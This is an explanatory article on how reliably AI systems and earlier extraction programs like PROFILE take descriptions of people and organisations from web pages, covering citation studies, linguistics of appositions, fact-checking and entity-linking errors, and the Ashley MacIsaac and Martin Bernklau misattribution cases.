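# Can AI systems trust descriptions of people and organisations taken from the web?

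## How descriptions are taken from web pages and reused in generated text

Descriptions of people and organisations are short phrases that identify them, such as "Italy's former prime minister" or "the political arm of the Irish Republican Army". Since the 1990s researchers have built programs that collect these phrases from online text and reuse them in new sentences. AI systems that search the web now do much the same for millions of queries a day, using pages that nobody has vetted. Whether a reader should trust the result depends on what happens to the phrase between the page and the new sentence. An early program from Columbia University is small enough to follow through every stage.

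An entity is a particular person, organisation or place that a text names. A description is a noun phrase (a group of words built around a noun) that tells the reader who or what an entity is. Writers often put it straight before the name, as a premodifier ("former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi"), or next to the name and set off by commas, as an apposition ("Sinn Fein, the political arm of the Irish Republican Army"). *The ApposCorpus* (2020), a dataset for programs that write appositions, classes them as non-essential, meaning that the sentence is still grammatical without them. Information extraction automatically converts running text into structured records, such as a name paired with a description.

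### The steps of PROFILE

*Building a Generation Knowledge Source using Internet-Accessible Newswire* (Radev and McKeown, 1997) describes PROFILE, a program that grew out of work on news summaries. A summary has to tell readers who people are, but the article it condenses may not do so. For example, the American pilot Scott O'Grady was unknown to the public until he was shot down in Bosnia in June 1995. Someone who picked up the story days later would have needed the descriptions in the first news reports. PROFILE saved such descriptions for later use, collecting all those it found for one entity into a profile.

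Radev and McKeown first looked for names in 1.4 megabytes of Reuters newswire from March to June 1995. A tagger (software that labels each word with its part of speech) processed the text, and a pattern-matching program then extracted every run of two or three words labelled as proper nouns. This gave 2,150 distinct candidates. Radev and McKeown checked them by hand and found that 1,139 (53%), including "Prime Minister" and "Egyptian President", were not names.

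To remove candidates that were not real names, PROFILE discarded any that contained a word listed in WordNet, an electronic English dictionary that links words by meaning. This removed "Prime Minister" but kept "Silvio Berlusconi". The filter left 421 names, all of them real. However, the hand count implies that there were about 1,011 real names among the candidates, so the filter discarded nearly 600 of them. It rejects names like "Rice University", for example, because WordNet lists rice as a food. Radev and McKeown accepted these losses because, they argued, precision (how much of what a program keeps is right) matters more than recall (how much of what is there it finds) for a program that writes sentences.

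For each remaining name, PROFILE built a search pattern to find the name in text and used a grammar to identify a noun phrase directly before or after it. In a Reuters story that mentioned "Italy's former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi", the pattern found the name and the grammar matched the words before it: a proper noun, a possessive, two words tagged as adjectives ("former" and "prime") and a noun. The grammar could match phrases as short as "President" in "President Bill Clinton" and as long as "the former head of Italy's Gucci fashion dynasty". It did not yet handle relative clauses, so PROFILE would have missed descriptions such as "who once ran the bank".

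PROFILE then sorted each phrase into a rough category by looking up its key word in WordNet and moving up to more general words. "Minister" leads to "leader", so PROFILE put the Berlusconi phrase under occupation. The lookup was not enough for "arm", in the Sinn Fein phrase, so the researchers added it by hand to a list of words that signal an organisation.

The database stored the phrase with its source, the date of entry and the number of times the program had found it. The profile for John Major, then the British prime minister, held four descriptions.

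| Description stored for "John Major" | Times found |
|---|---|
| british prime minister | 75 |
| prime minister | 58 |
| a defiant british prime minister | 2 |
| his british counterpart | 1 |

The last of these is useless outside its original sentence, because "his" refers to somebody else. In a 1998 study of how writers choose descriptions, Radev took up the separate problem of which usable phrase suits a new sentence.

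In the last step, PROFILE made each description reusable by converting it into a functional description, a nested set of labelled slots that a sentence generator named SURGE could take as input. A generator can only paste a plain string of words, but when the grammar is labelled it can also combine phrases, for example by merging "president Yeltsin" and "president Clinton" into "presidents Yeltsin and Clinton". *Generating Natural Language Summaries from Multiple On-Line Sources* (Radev and McKeown, 1998), a longer account, prints the record for Berlusconi. It is an apposition with two halves. One half has "Italy" as possessor, "former" and "prime" as modifiers, and "minister" as head noun; the other has slots for his first and last names. The slots hold only grammar, so "former" is stored like any other modifier and no slot records when Berlusconi held the office.

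### What the 90% measures

Radev and McKeown tested the extraction by picking names at random from the list of 421 and checking the descriptions that PROFILE had retrieved for them. Of 611 descriptions, 551 were correct, or 90.2%. (Because they sampled names, and one name can bring in many phrases, the margin of error is probably wider than the two or three points that 611 separate draws would give.)

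The 60 failures were split roughly equally between tagging errors and attachment errors. In a tagging error, the tagger gave a word the wrong part of speech, so the grammar cut the phrase in the wrong place. In an attachment error, the program linked a noun phrase to a name it did not belong to. For example, in the invented sentence "She met the president's lawyer, John Smith", a program that links "president" to the name would wrongly describe Smith as a president.

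Both are extraction errors. The evaluation reports no case in which PROFILE extracted a description correctly but the newswire was wrong, and it gives no sign that anyone looked for one. If Reuters had mistakenly called Berlusconi "Italy's former president" and PROFILE had copied the phrase faithfully, the description would have counted as correct. The 90.2% figure is a good result for 1997, but it only measures how often PROFILE recovered what journalists had written, whether or not they were right.

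That gap mattered little at the time, because PROFILE drew on Reuters, CNN's website and the news feeds that reached Columbia's own servers, and editors were responsible for most of that material. But the researchers planned to connect the program to a search engine such as Lycos or AltaVista and treat all the indexed web documents that mentioned an entity as a news corpus. They also considered extracting descriptions from e-mail. By the time of the 1998 account, the move to the web had begun. Anyone on the internet could type a name into a web form and send a robot to look for documents that mentioned it, and the descriptions it found went into the same database as those from Reuters. The program had no way to distinguish a press release or a hoax from a wire story, and its reading software would work about as well on any of them, at least where the prose was equally tidy.

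### The same job without a database

Later researchers kept PROFILE's approach of extracting descriptions first and using them afterwards, but improved its parts. In *Offline Strategies for Online Question Answering*, Fleischman, Hovy and Echihabi (2003) used facts extracted in advance to answer "Who is …?" questions, and got 25% more of them right than a leading system that searched the web for each question. The dataset *PoMo* (2019) was built from the New York Times, CNN and the Daily Mail, using a full grammatical parser instead of PROFILE's patterns.

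A search-augmented language model needs no such store, because it searches the web and writes its answer from what it finds. This is called grounding, which means basing generated text on retrieved source material instead of only on what the model learned in training. Google defines it as the ability to connect a model's output to "verifiable sources of information". A reader can check a verifiable source, but the source may still be wrong.

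The model first decides whether the question needs a search. If so, it writes a query and receives a list of results, each with a title, an address and some text. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its reasoning models can then open a page, look for particular words on it, or search again before writing an answer with links. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the equivalent page for the Claude models, lists the usual triggers for a search, which include questions about people and organisations whose details may have changed.

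In Anthropic's sample response to a question about Claude Shannon's birth date, the citation consists of a web address, a page title and an extract of at most 150 characters, in which Wikipedia calls Shannon "an American mathematician, electrical engineer, computer scientist". The search result behind the citation also includes a date. Together they provide a name, a description, a source and a date, as a PROFILE record does, but without the frequency count and for a single conversation only. PROFILE logged the day an entry was added to the database, while Anthropic's field gives the date the site was last updated. A description may already have been out of date on either day.

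The model now does internally what PROFILE did in separate steps: finding names, cutting out phrases, sorting them and rebuilding the grammar. This produces far better prose, but researchers no longer have a list of 611 stored phrases to check, so they have to work backwards from the finished answers.

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When ChatGPT searched, it issued about three queries per question and got back 43 web addresses on average, while Claude issued fewer than two and got back 17. Answers on both platforms cited about four pages. The researchers split answers into single claims and used language models to check each claim against the pages. At least 15 to 20% of claims had no support in any page the search had returned, cited or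 not, and these claims also scored lowest for accuracy. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, but neither site appeared in Claude's results.

Models often cite pages they have not opened. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on facts that had changed after their training ended. GPT-5.6 Luna, a light OpenAI model, answered from snippets alone, the short extracts shown under the titles of search results, 53.6% of the time. When asked in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, it ran one search and opened none of the 18 results. It confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

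Searching the web still helps a lot. On claims of this kind, the same model was right 56% of the time without the web and 97% of the time with it. Opening the pages helps further. Across seven model configurations given identical search results, answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model cited a page it had opened.

Every phrase in PROFILE's database had appeared next to the name in some article, because the program had no other source. A language model also has a great deal of stored knowledge, some of it old, and this difference is more fundamental than the choice of sources. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a study of models that carry out long searches, found that they mostly search the web for support for their own hypotheses and often don't use good evidence they have retrieved. A description may therefore be based very little on the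 page linked beside it.

### Five premises

Suppose a reader sees "Italy's former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi" in a generated sentence and wants to know whether to believe the description. The argument for believing it depends on five premises.

1. The reading was correct. The program took the phrase that the writer had applied to this name, and took it whole. This is the only premise that PROFILE's evaluation tested.
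2. The description belongs to the right entity. The person in the source is the person in the new sentence, and not somebody else with the same name. PROFILE went by spelling alone, to the point of keeping separate profiles for "Dole" and "Bob Dole".
3. The source is reliable, in the sense that what it stated about the entity was true when it appeared.
4. The description is still true. Berlusconi left office in January 1995, so "former" was right for the Reuters story. It became wrong in June 2001, when Berlusconi returned as prime minister. (Radev and McKeown planned a rule for the opposite case, which would turn "prime minister" into "former prime minister" once a successor appeared.)
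5. Nothing was added. The new sentence commits its writer to no more than the source did.

The last premise sounds like a formality, but it can fail in a sentence where every word is defensible. The 1998 account includes a sample summary of four reports on bombings in Israel, which states that "Reuters reported that the radical Muslim group Hamas had claimed responsibility". The structured records of those four reports held only the name Hamas. "Radical Muslim group" came from the database of older descriptions. A reader would naturally suppose that Reuters had used the phrase in its report of the bombing, and the summariser had no grounds for implying that. (The example was partly a demonstration: Radev and McKeown noted elsewhere in the same article that they had not finished the module for putting stored descriptions into summaries.)

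If all five premises hold, the description is true. The trouble is that all five have to hold at once. Suppose the reading is correct 90% of the time, as in PROFILE's test, and suppose each of the other four holds 95% of the time in the cases where the ones before it hold. The chance that the whole argument goes through is then

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.73.

More than a quarter of the descriptions lack full support, though no single step looks bad. For 95% of descriptions to have full support, each of the five steps would have to hold about 99% of the time. The 95% figures are only illustrations; nobody measured them for PROFILE. The 73% is the share of descriptions for which the reader has a sound reason to believe what the sentence asserts. The other 27% are not necessarily false, since a careless source is sometimes right and a phrase tied to the wrong person may happen to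 fit.

The proviso "in the cases where the ones before it hold" is needed because failures can be linked. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how strongly in *Verified Misguidance*, where they used a language model to grade 761,495 citations from ten search-augmented models. In 30.6% of the citations, the answer distorted the cited page or had no basis in it, which roughly means that the system misread the page or added to it. In 27.1%, the page was the wrong kind of source for the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question, which bears on reliability. In 5.1%, the purpose of the page did not suit the question. All three failures occurred together in 0.42% of citations, the same figure that multiplying the three rates gives, and Seo and colleagues concluded that the failures are independent.

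Misrepresenting a page and citing an unsuitable one are nearly independent faults. The study's other published figures imply that about 6.6% of citations had both, compared with the 8.3% expected if the faults were independent. This small difference fits another of the study's findings, that models that stick closely to their sources tend to choose worse ones. It(.) has little effect on the overall estimate. Multiplying the two success rates suggests that 51% of citations pass both tests, and the actual share is about 49%. These citations were for questions from expert forums, not descriptions of people, so the rates may not carry over. But they do suggest that a tester can measure the two faults separately and multiply the success rates to get a roughly correct estimate.

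Multiplying in this way treats each premise as something that either holds or fails. The likelihood ratio measures how much a particular piece of evidence should change a reader's mind about a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

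In data from Walters and colleagues, a contradiction between an answer and the page it cites is evidence that the answer is out of date. The cited page contradicted the answer for 27 of 33 citations attached to outdated answers (82%) and 6 of 694 attached to current answers (0.9%), a likelihood ratio of about 95. Before anyone checks the link, the odds that a citation in this sample belongs to an outdated answer are 33 to 694, a probability of about 1 in 22. If the page contradicts the answer, the odds rise to 27 to 6, a probability of 82%.

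Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't help answer the question, however reputable its source. The old article on PayPal's site has a ratio close to 1, because it would be there whether or not Chriss had since left the company. Finding it gives a reader almost no reason to think that Chriss had stayed.

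## What a short description claims

A short description can contain several claims. One of Radev and McKeown's examples is "maverick French ex-soccer boss", which describes the businessman Bernard Tapie. Anyone who repeats it claims that Tapie is French, that he held a senior post in soccer, that he no longer holds it, and that he is a maverick. Public records can settle the first three claims but not the last.

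### Four kinds of description

Most descriptions of people and organisations fall into four kinds, which differ in what would make them true and who could check whether they are.

| Kind | Example | What would make it true | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office or role | "British prime minister" | The person holds the post | Anyone with access to the official record |
| Classification | "the political arm of the Irish Republican Army" | The organisation meets the standard for the category | Someone who knows how the organisation works, once people agree on the standard |
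| Evaluation | "defiant", "maverick", "leading" | The person or company meets a standard that the phrase leaves out | Nobody, until someone supplies the standard |
| Accusation | "fraudster" | The person did something wrong, usually on purpose | A court, or an investigator with the evidence |

Offices are the easiest claims to check, but a description can still be wrong if it swaps one title for another that most readers would treat as interchangeable. On 22 June 1995 John Major resigned as leader of the Conservative Party to force a leadership contest, but stayed on as prime minister. Until he won the contest on 4 July, a description that called him "Conservative leader" instead of "British prime minister" would have been wrong.

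The phrase "political arm of" is hard to check because "arm" implies some degree of control, and nobody has fixed how much. Sinn Fein's leaders maintained that it was a separate party from the IRA. Two people could agree about every member the two organisations shared and still disagree about whether Sinn Fein was an "arm". A checker who finds the phrase in many newspapers learns how newspapers classify Sinn Fein, but that doesn't settle whether the classification is correct.

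Some evaluations are partly factual. "Defiant" implies that Major refused to give way to somebody, and a reader could check that. Whether the refusal was defiance, stubbornness or principle is a matter of opinion. "Leading" is harder to check, because a "leading carmaker" might lead in sales, profits or reputation, in one country or worldwide. Nearly any company leads by some measure, so the word is convenient for companies describing themselves.

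To call someone a "fraudster" is to claim that they deceived others on purpose, for gain. Adding a word can make the claim much easier to check. Court records can settle whether somebody is a "convicted fraudster", and "alleged fraudster" means only that someone made the allegation. But accusations can also look like job titles. Another of Radev and McKeown's examples is "Gilberto Rodriguez Orejuela, the head of the Cali cocaine cartel". It has the same grammar as "the former head of Italy's Gucci fashion dynasty". In WordNet "head" and "minister" both lead to "leader", so PROFILE would put a drug trafficker in the same category as a prime minister. Rodriguez Orejuela later pleaded guilty to trafficking charges, so the phrase was fair, but the program would have sorted it the same way if he had been innocent.

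### Descriptions chosen for one article and moved to another

Many descriptions may be true of the same person, and writers choose one that suits the story. Radev (1998), in *Learning Correlations between Linguistic Indicators and Semantic Constraints*, gives the example of Bill Clinton, then US president. A 1996 article on elections called him "the democratic presidential candidate", and a 1997 article about a false bomb alert in Little Rock, Arkansas, called him "an Arkansas native".

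Radev wanted a program to make this kind of choice. The study used 19,473 newswire stories from October 1997 to early January 1998, in which PROFILE had found descriptions of 11,504 people. For each description, Radev recorded the words around it, the length of the article, the person's name and the rest of that person's profile. A rule-learning program called Ripper then looked for patterns that predicted the WordNet categories of the words in the description. One rule was that if "inflation" appears nearby, the description probably contains a word for a politician. Another was that "Celine" nearby predicts a word for a North American, presumably because of the Canadian singer Celine Dion.

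Radev trained the program on 90% of the people and tested it on the rest. The best version predicted the categories in the journalists' descriptions with an average precision of 88.9% and recall of 63.4%. With only 500 training examples, recall was below 3%.

Like PROFILE's 90%, these figures measure agreement with journalists, not truth, and an example from Radev suggests how the two can differ. Ung Huot, a Cambodian politician, went from foreign minister to prime minister while the study was running. Radev writes that if a sentence needs a description giving both his country and his political post, the best choice is "Cambodian foreign minister". It is the only phrase in his printed profile that gives both, but it names the office he had left.

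A description can mislead even when it is current and attached to the right person. Suppose a program adds "the Democratic presidential candidate" to a 1996 report that Clinton signed a welfare bill. The phrase is true, but it suggests that he signed the bill to win votes. Calling Clinton "an Arkansas native" in a report that the government gave a contract to an Arkansas company hints at favouritism. Readers assume that a writer had a reason for including a detail, and they infer what it was. In both cases, the only premise that fails is the fifth, that nothing was added.

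*Experimental Evidence for the Truth Conditional Contribution and Shifting Information Status of Appositives* (Syrett and Koev, 2014) repeats two examples from the linguist Christopher Potts: "Charlie, a pizza delivery person, is at the door!" and "Charlie, an infamous axe murderer, is at the door!" The main claim is the same in both, but the description determines how the listener should respond. Radev's rules give some protection against reusing a description where it doesn't fit, because they favour the kind of phrase that journalists use in similar contexts. However, they rely on nearby words and do not model what a reader will infer.

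### Claims in the background

In the sentence "My friend Sophie, a classical violinist, performed a piece by Mozart", the main claim is that Sophie performed the piece. The phrase between the commas, an apposition, also claims that she is a violinist, but as background. A pre-modifier, as in "classical violinist Sophie", does the same without commas. Linguists call the main claim "at issue" and the background "not at issue". One way to test the difference is to see which claim people think a flat denial refers to. Syrett and Koev gave 38 students sentences like the one about Sophie, each followed by a reply beginning with "No", and asked them to choose how the reply should continue. The students chose to deny the main claim 73.9% of the time and the apposition or relative clause 26.1% of the time.

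This suggests that descriptions are awkward to challenge in conversation, but not that readers believe false ones. There is some older evidence for that from a 1985 study, in which the psychologist Linda Baker gave students a passage about how Ronald Reagan entertained legislators at home "as governor of Montana". Most of the students knew that Reagan had been governor of California, but only 24% noticed the problem when Baker asked them to underline anything that was hard to understand. When Baker warned them that some passages contained facts that conflicted with what they knew, 51% noticed it.

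Baker and Wagner (1987), in *Evaluating information for truthfulness*, tested whether people are more likely to miss an error when it is outside the main clause. They played 64 sentences to 32 students, who had to call each one true or false. In 36 of the sentences, one well-known fact was wrong, 18 times in the main clause and 18 times in a clause between commas. On average, students caught 16.00 of the main-clause errors and 14.59 of the errors between commas, so they missed 11% and 19% respectively.

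In a second experiment, 63 students read short paragraphs at their own pace and underlined anything false, such as a clause that associated hieroglyphics with the Russians. Baker and Wagner excluded missed errors when the student turned out not to know the correct fact. Students caught 80% of the remaining errors in main clauses and 69% of those in clauses between commas. When the same two facts were joined by "and", their order made almost no difference (78% and 79%), so the result does not depend on which fact comes last. Students later recognised about 90% of the false facts, wherever they had appeared, so they had taken in the false clauses even when they failed to underline them.

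Syrett and Koev's results seem to point the other way. They asked 60 students to judge sentences such as "Australia, which is a planet, is in the Southern hemisphere", in which only the background clause is false. Students called these sentences true just 6% of the time, and were confident in their answers. Apparently people do count a false description against the whole sentence when they notice it.

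The two results are compatible, because almost anyone would notice that Australia is not a planet, while plausible errors are harder to spot. When experimenters asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Nobody made this mistake when the question named Nixon instead of Moses. A description that a program has copied from a real page will usually be plausible. The people in these experiments also mostly knew the right answer, whereas someone who asks a search-augmented model who a person is generally does not.

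In Syrett and Koev's study, students were more likely to call a sentence true despite a false clause when that clause was inflammatory, such as a claim that a public figure is a convicted murderer. They called sentences with clauses like "Australia, which is part of the Axis of Evil" true 16% of the time. Syrett and Koev suggest that students sometimes ignored such an obviously false clause and judged the rest of the sentence. The effect is small and comes from one experiment, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if readers were most careful about accusations.

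Neither pair of researchers tested phrases placed before a name, as in "fraudster John Smith", so we can only guess the size of the effect there. Studies of other background content give the idea some support. Masia, Garassino and colleagues (2023), in *Recalling presupposed information*, tested what Italian speakers took from politicians' tweets. Content in definite descriptions (phrases like "the failed reform") seemed to get less attention than content implied by verbs of change such as "stop". Thoma, Becker and Kißler (2023), in *Presuppositions are more persuasive than assertions if addressees accommodate them*, found that advertisements and political statements could be more persuasive when they presented new information as already known. But they tested words such as "too" and "again", so their results are fairly weak evidence about descriptions.

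### Whether automatic fact-checkers catch descriptions

Readers' inattention would matter less if software did the checking. Many checkers, like the one that Amani and colleagues used, start by splitting a text into single claims. An ideal splitter would divide the invented sentence "Maverick financier Jane Roe left the bank on Monday" into three claims: that Roe left the bank on Monday, that she is a financier, and that she is a maverick.

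Many splitters have rules that detect clauses, but a description usually isn't a clause. In *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), a language model splits each sentence, then a grammar test checks the results for clauses joined by a conjunction, adverbial clauses, and relative clauses with their own subject. An ordinary apposition or pre-modifier contains no clause, so the Jane Roe sentence would pass as a single claim. Another test checks for lost names, dates and numbers, so it would catch the loss of "Irish Republican Army" during splitting, but not the loss of "defiant" or "fraudster".

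Other recent work has similar gaps. *Rule-Based Approaches to Atomic Sentence Extraction* (2026), which tested hand-written splitting rules on 100 sentences, lists appositions among the structures that the rules should handle better. The instructions in *DecMetrics* (2025) tell a model to return a claim unchanged if it is already "simple", and a sentence with one verb and a loaded description might well look simple. (A capable model may still separate out a description that no rule mentions, so these rules do not reveal how often descriptions escape.)

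Checking a description without splitting it into separate claims is risky because evidence for some parts can lead a checker to accept the others. Tran and colleagues found that when most parts of a compound scientific claim had good support, their checker tended to accept the whole claim, including the part that was wrong. Splitting the claims raised its accuracy from 54.1% to 79.9% on SciFact, a collection of dense scientific claims. Similarly, a dozen pages confirming that Roe left the bank could lead a checker to accept "maverick" too.

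People who label training data make a related mistake. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) examined cases where annotators disagreed about whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators tended to accept the second sentence even when it added a little information, often in a modifier or parenthesis. A checker trained on such labels may learn to accept these additions too.

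Language models also seem to give more weight to a sentence's main claim. Kim and Misra (2025), in *Hey, wait a minute*, gave ten small models sentences such as "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous". They generated replies to each half separately, then measured how probable each reply was after the full sentence. Replies about the fame were more probable than replies about the pasta, and the difference was larger in models trained to follow instructions. Responding to the main claim is good conversational behaviour, but the pattern may not carry over to fact-checking or to today's much larger models.

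*CLATTER* (2025) goes further, splitting "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into several claims, including "the motorcycle is blue", and rejecting the whole sentence if any claim lacks support. But its list also includes "the doors are paint", which suggests that splitting can change the meaning. A program that splits "former prime minister" this way may check whether Berlusconi is prime minister, and "alleged fraudster" would become an outright accusation. *MedSNIP* (2026), which deals with medical claims, keeps such phrases whole, so "Drug X is an antihistamine containing compound Z" counts as one claim. This keeps "former" and "alleged" attached to the words they modify, but a single verdict then has to cover the whole phrase.

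Fact-checking can leave out evaluative words. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) counts a set of claims as complete if it captures "all verifiable facts" in the sentence, so a system that splits the sentence into claims can omit "maverick" without penalty. This is reasonable, since no web page could verify the word, but a reader told that the sentence passed a fact-check may assume that "maverick" passed too.

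Claimify, the program described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), usefully puts brackets around descriptions it adds from context. If a question about celebrities leads to the sentence "John has called for peace", the program may write "John [a celebrity]". The brackets show that the description is an inference and so less reliable. Similar brackets around "radical Muslim group" in the Columbia summary would have fixed the misleading attribution to Reuters.

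A more optimistic view is that descriptions should be easier to check than whole narratives because they are short. A description typically links one name to one property, with no sequence of events to untangle. The results from Tran and colleagues fit this view. Splitting claims improved accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on FEVER, a collection of mostly single-fact claims, because there was little left to split. The optimistic view is largely right for descriptions of the offices people have held. A checker can restate the description as a separate claim, such as "Silvio Berlusconi was prime minister of Italy", and look it up.

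A short phrase may need a lot of evidence because it leaves out the events it summarises. To check "fraudster" when there is no conviction, for example, someone has to establish what the person said, to whom, whether they knew it was false and what they gained by it.

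## Whether the description belongs to the right person or organisation

A program can copy "convicted fraudster" correctly from an accurate page and still libel someone if it attaches the phrase to the wrong person. This can happen when two people share a name, or when a name merely appears near a description, as a court reporter's name appears above an account of somebody else's crime. A program can also split one person's information across several records, an error that is harder to notice.

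### A musician and another man's convictions

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, Nova Scotia, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because of false claims in a Google AI Overview, the generated summary that often appears above Google's search results. According to Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*, the claims were that he had been convicted of sexual assault, internet luring and other offences, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac said they came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. The First Nation apologised to him publicly.

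Nothing in the news coverage suggests that those articles were wrong about the other man. Someone who checked each one could have found real convictions, correctly reported by a reliable publisher, and still have missed the error. To find it, they would have had to check whether the man in the articles was the fiddler.

News outlets disagree about how closely Ashley MacIsaac's name matched the other man's. Global News reports that they shared a last name. In *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation*, a report for the Cape Breton Post, Godin writes that the other man had a "similar name" and places him in Newfoundland. mxdwn's *Ashley MacIsaac Cancels Show After AI Claims He’s a Sex Offender* (2025) describes him as "another person of the same name", which makes the mistake look more excusable than it probably was. If only the surnames matched, the first names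 should have been enough to tell the men apart. Google did not confirm MacIsaac's explanation. Its spokesperson said only that the company learns from cases in which its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context".

MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026. In an interview that rdnewsnow carried in May, he said the label had made him fear for his safety on stage. He dropped the suit on 29 July without giving a reason (Ridder, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), so no court has tested his account.

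### A reporter and the defendants he wrote about

In August 2024 the German journalist Martin Bernklau looked himself up in Microsoft's Copilot. Futurism reports that he used the version built into Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Copilot described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric hospital and a man who cheated widows. These descriptions were of defendants whose cases he had covered, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. Copilot also gave his address, telephone number and directions to his home. Prosecutors turned down his criminal complaint because no real person had written the accusations. The claims disappeared after a data protection official contacted Microsoft, but they were back within days.

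Bernklau's name appeared on the pages because he wrote them, not because they described someone with the same name. Strictly, the first premise also fails, since no writer had applied those descriptions to him. One quoted answer began "A 54-year-old man named Martin Bernklau", which hints at what went wrong. German newspapers usually withhold defendants' names and write something like "a 54-year-old man from Calw", so the reporter's name may well have been the only full name on the page.

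It is less clear whether the error came from Copilot's training or from its web search. In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), the computing lecturer Simon Thorne blames training, because Bernklau's articles had presumably taught the model to associate his name with words for crimes. On this view, a permanent fix would mean removing his name from his own articles. Microsoft instead added a prepared response about the case. But The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* reports that Copilot had also cited videos, most of them irrelevant, including one of the Nuremberg trials. When The Decoder's writer asked about Bernklau after the story broke, both Copilot and a rival, Perplexity, drew on the new press coverage and correctly described him as the victim of a false accusation. So search results could change the answer,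 at least by then.

PROFILE would rarely have made this mistake, because it accepted only phrases directly before or after a name. A language model can connect a name with a description ten sentences away. This is usually an advantage, but it also gives the model more chances to attach a description to the wrong name, such as one in a byline or photo credit, or that of a lawyer. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) mentions a graphic designer who illustrated a Sydney Morning Herald story about an old case of child murder. An AI summary apparently mistook the designer for the alleged murderer.

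Readers can make the same inference without a language model. The AI Incident Database includes an earlier Australian case in which Google's image results often showed photographs of a Mr Trkulja alongside those of well-known underworld figures. Courts disagreed about whether he could argue that the results made him look like a convicted criminal.

### One person in several records

PROFILE had separate profiles for "Robert Dole", "Dole" and "Bob Dole", although all three names referred to the senator who ran for US president in 1996. Radev and McKeown acknowledged that the program would also fail to identify "Clinton" and "Bill Clinton" as the same person.

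Splitting a person's record doesn't make any description in it false, but a search under one name can miss descriptions stored under another. Suppose the program had found "former senator" next to "Bob Dole" after he left the Senate. A sentence generator that looked up "Robert Dole" would still have found only "senator". The profile for "Dole" alone could instead mix descriptions of Bob Dole, the fruit company and Elizabeth Dole, who was then president of the American Red Cross.

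A program that joins split records needs a rule for deciding which names belong together, and spelling is a poor guide. *MediaGraph* (2026), a study of Indian news, gives the example of Bhupinder Singh and Bhupendra Singh, two people whose names differ by only three letters. Lalu Prasad and Lalu Prasad Yadav, however, are the same politician. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) gives more extreme examples: "MBTA" and "Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority" are the same organisation, while two different entities are both named "Brother Jack".

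*AutoOntic* (2026), a system that builds databases from text, uses a stricter test. It instructs a language model to merge two names only if every statement that is true of one is true of the other. "Chris Nolan" and "Christopher Nolan" pass, but "Nobel Prize" and "Nobel Prize in Physics" fail, and by the same reasoning a company and its subsidiary should fail. The instructions put precision far above recall because a wrong merge "destroys two entities permanently", whereas a missed merge leaves both intact.

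"Permanently" is too strong if the database records the source of each description, since somebody can then undo the merge. But preferring missed merges to wrong ones is sensible for descriptions of people, because a missed merge leaves a profile incomplete, while a wrong one can label a musician a sex offender.

### How a program links a name to an entity

Entity linking, the task of deciding which entity a name refers to, usually has three steps. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) gives the name "Judge Day" as an example.

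1. **Candidate list.** The program collects the entities that the name could refer to, often from Wikipedia or a similar database. Here the list has three American judges: Charles Bernard Day, Edward William Day and William Louis Day.
2. **Context comparison.** The program compares the text around the name with what it has on each candidate, such as places, dates, occupations and associates. If the page says that the judge was born in Alabama, Charles Bernard Day moves to the top.
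3. **Decision or abstention.** If one candidate is far enough ahead, the program chooses it. Otherwise it should ask the user, or report that the name is ambiguous.

Designers often don't let a system abstain when it is unclear whom a name refers to. One exception is *mimeo* (2026), which compiles a well-known expert's public work into instructions for AI agents. Before collecting anything, it runs a web search and uses a language model to judge whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the user picks a candidate, or the program stops if no user is present.

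*OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), which tests whether language models can match records of people and companies, takes nearly the opposite approach. Its instructions tell the model to look for contradictions, such as different dates or conflicting identity numbers, and to treat two records as the same entity if it finds none. With these instructions, GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 94.95%. The rule suits records with many dates and numbers, but two records that contain only a name can't contradict each other, so it would always merge them.

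This is one reason little-known people are the hardest to link. There is little text about them to compare, and it may lack a birth date or an employer. They may also be missing from the candidate list. If a page mentions a plumber called Michael Jordan and the list holds only people with Wikipedia articles, every candidate is wrong and the program should choose none of them. Programs can also mistake a little-known person for a famous one, as MacIsaac's case suggests. If the convicted man had no entry of his own, the fiddler may have been the obvious choice.

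An unusual name can cause trouble even earlier, when a system has to recognise that the name belongs to a person. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2026), Pham, Kairouz and colleagues tested 12 language models on about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, mineral, bacterium or syndrome. They report that the models recognised 20 to 40% fewer of these than of common American first names. "Adomite", for example, is a real surname, but popular models mistook it for a substance. The study didn't test whether the models could find the right person, but a program can't begin to do that if it doesn't recognise the name as a person's.

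### Tests of namesake confusion

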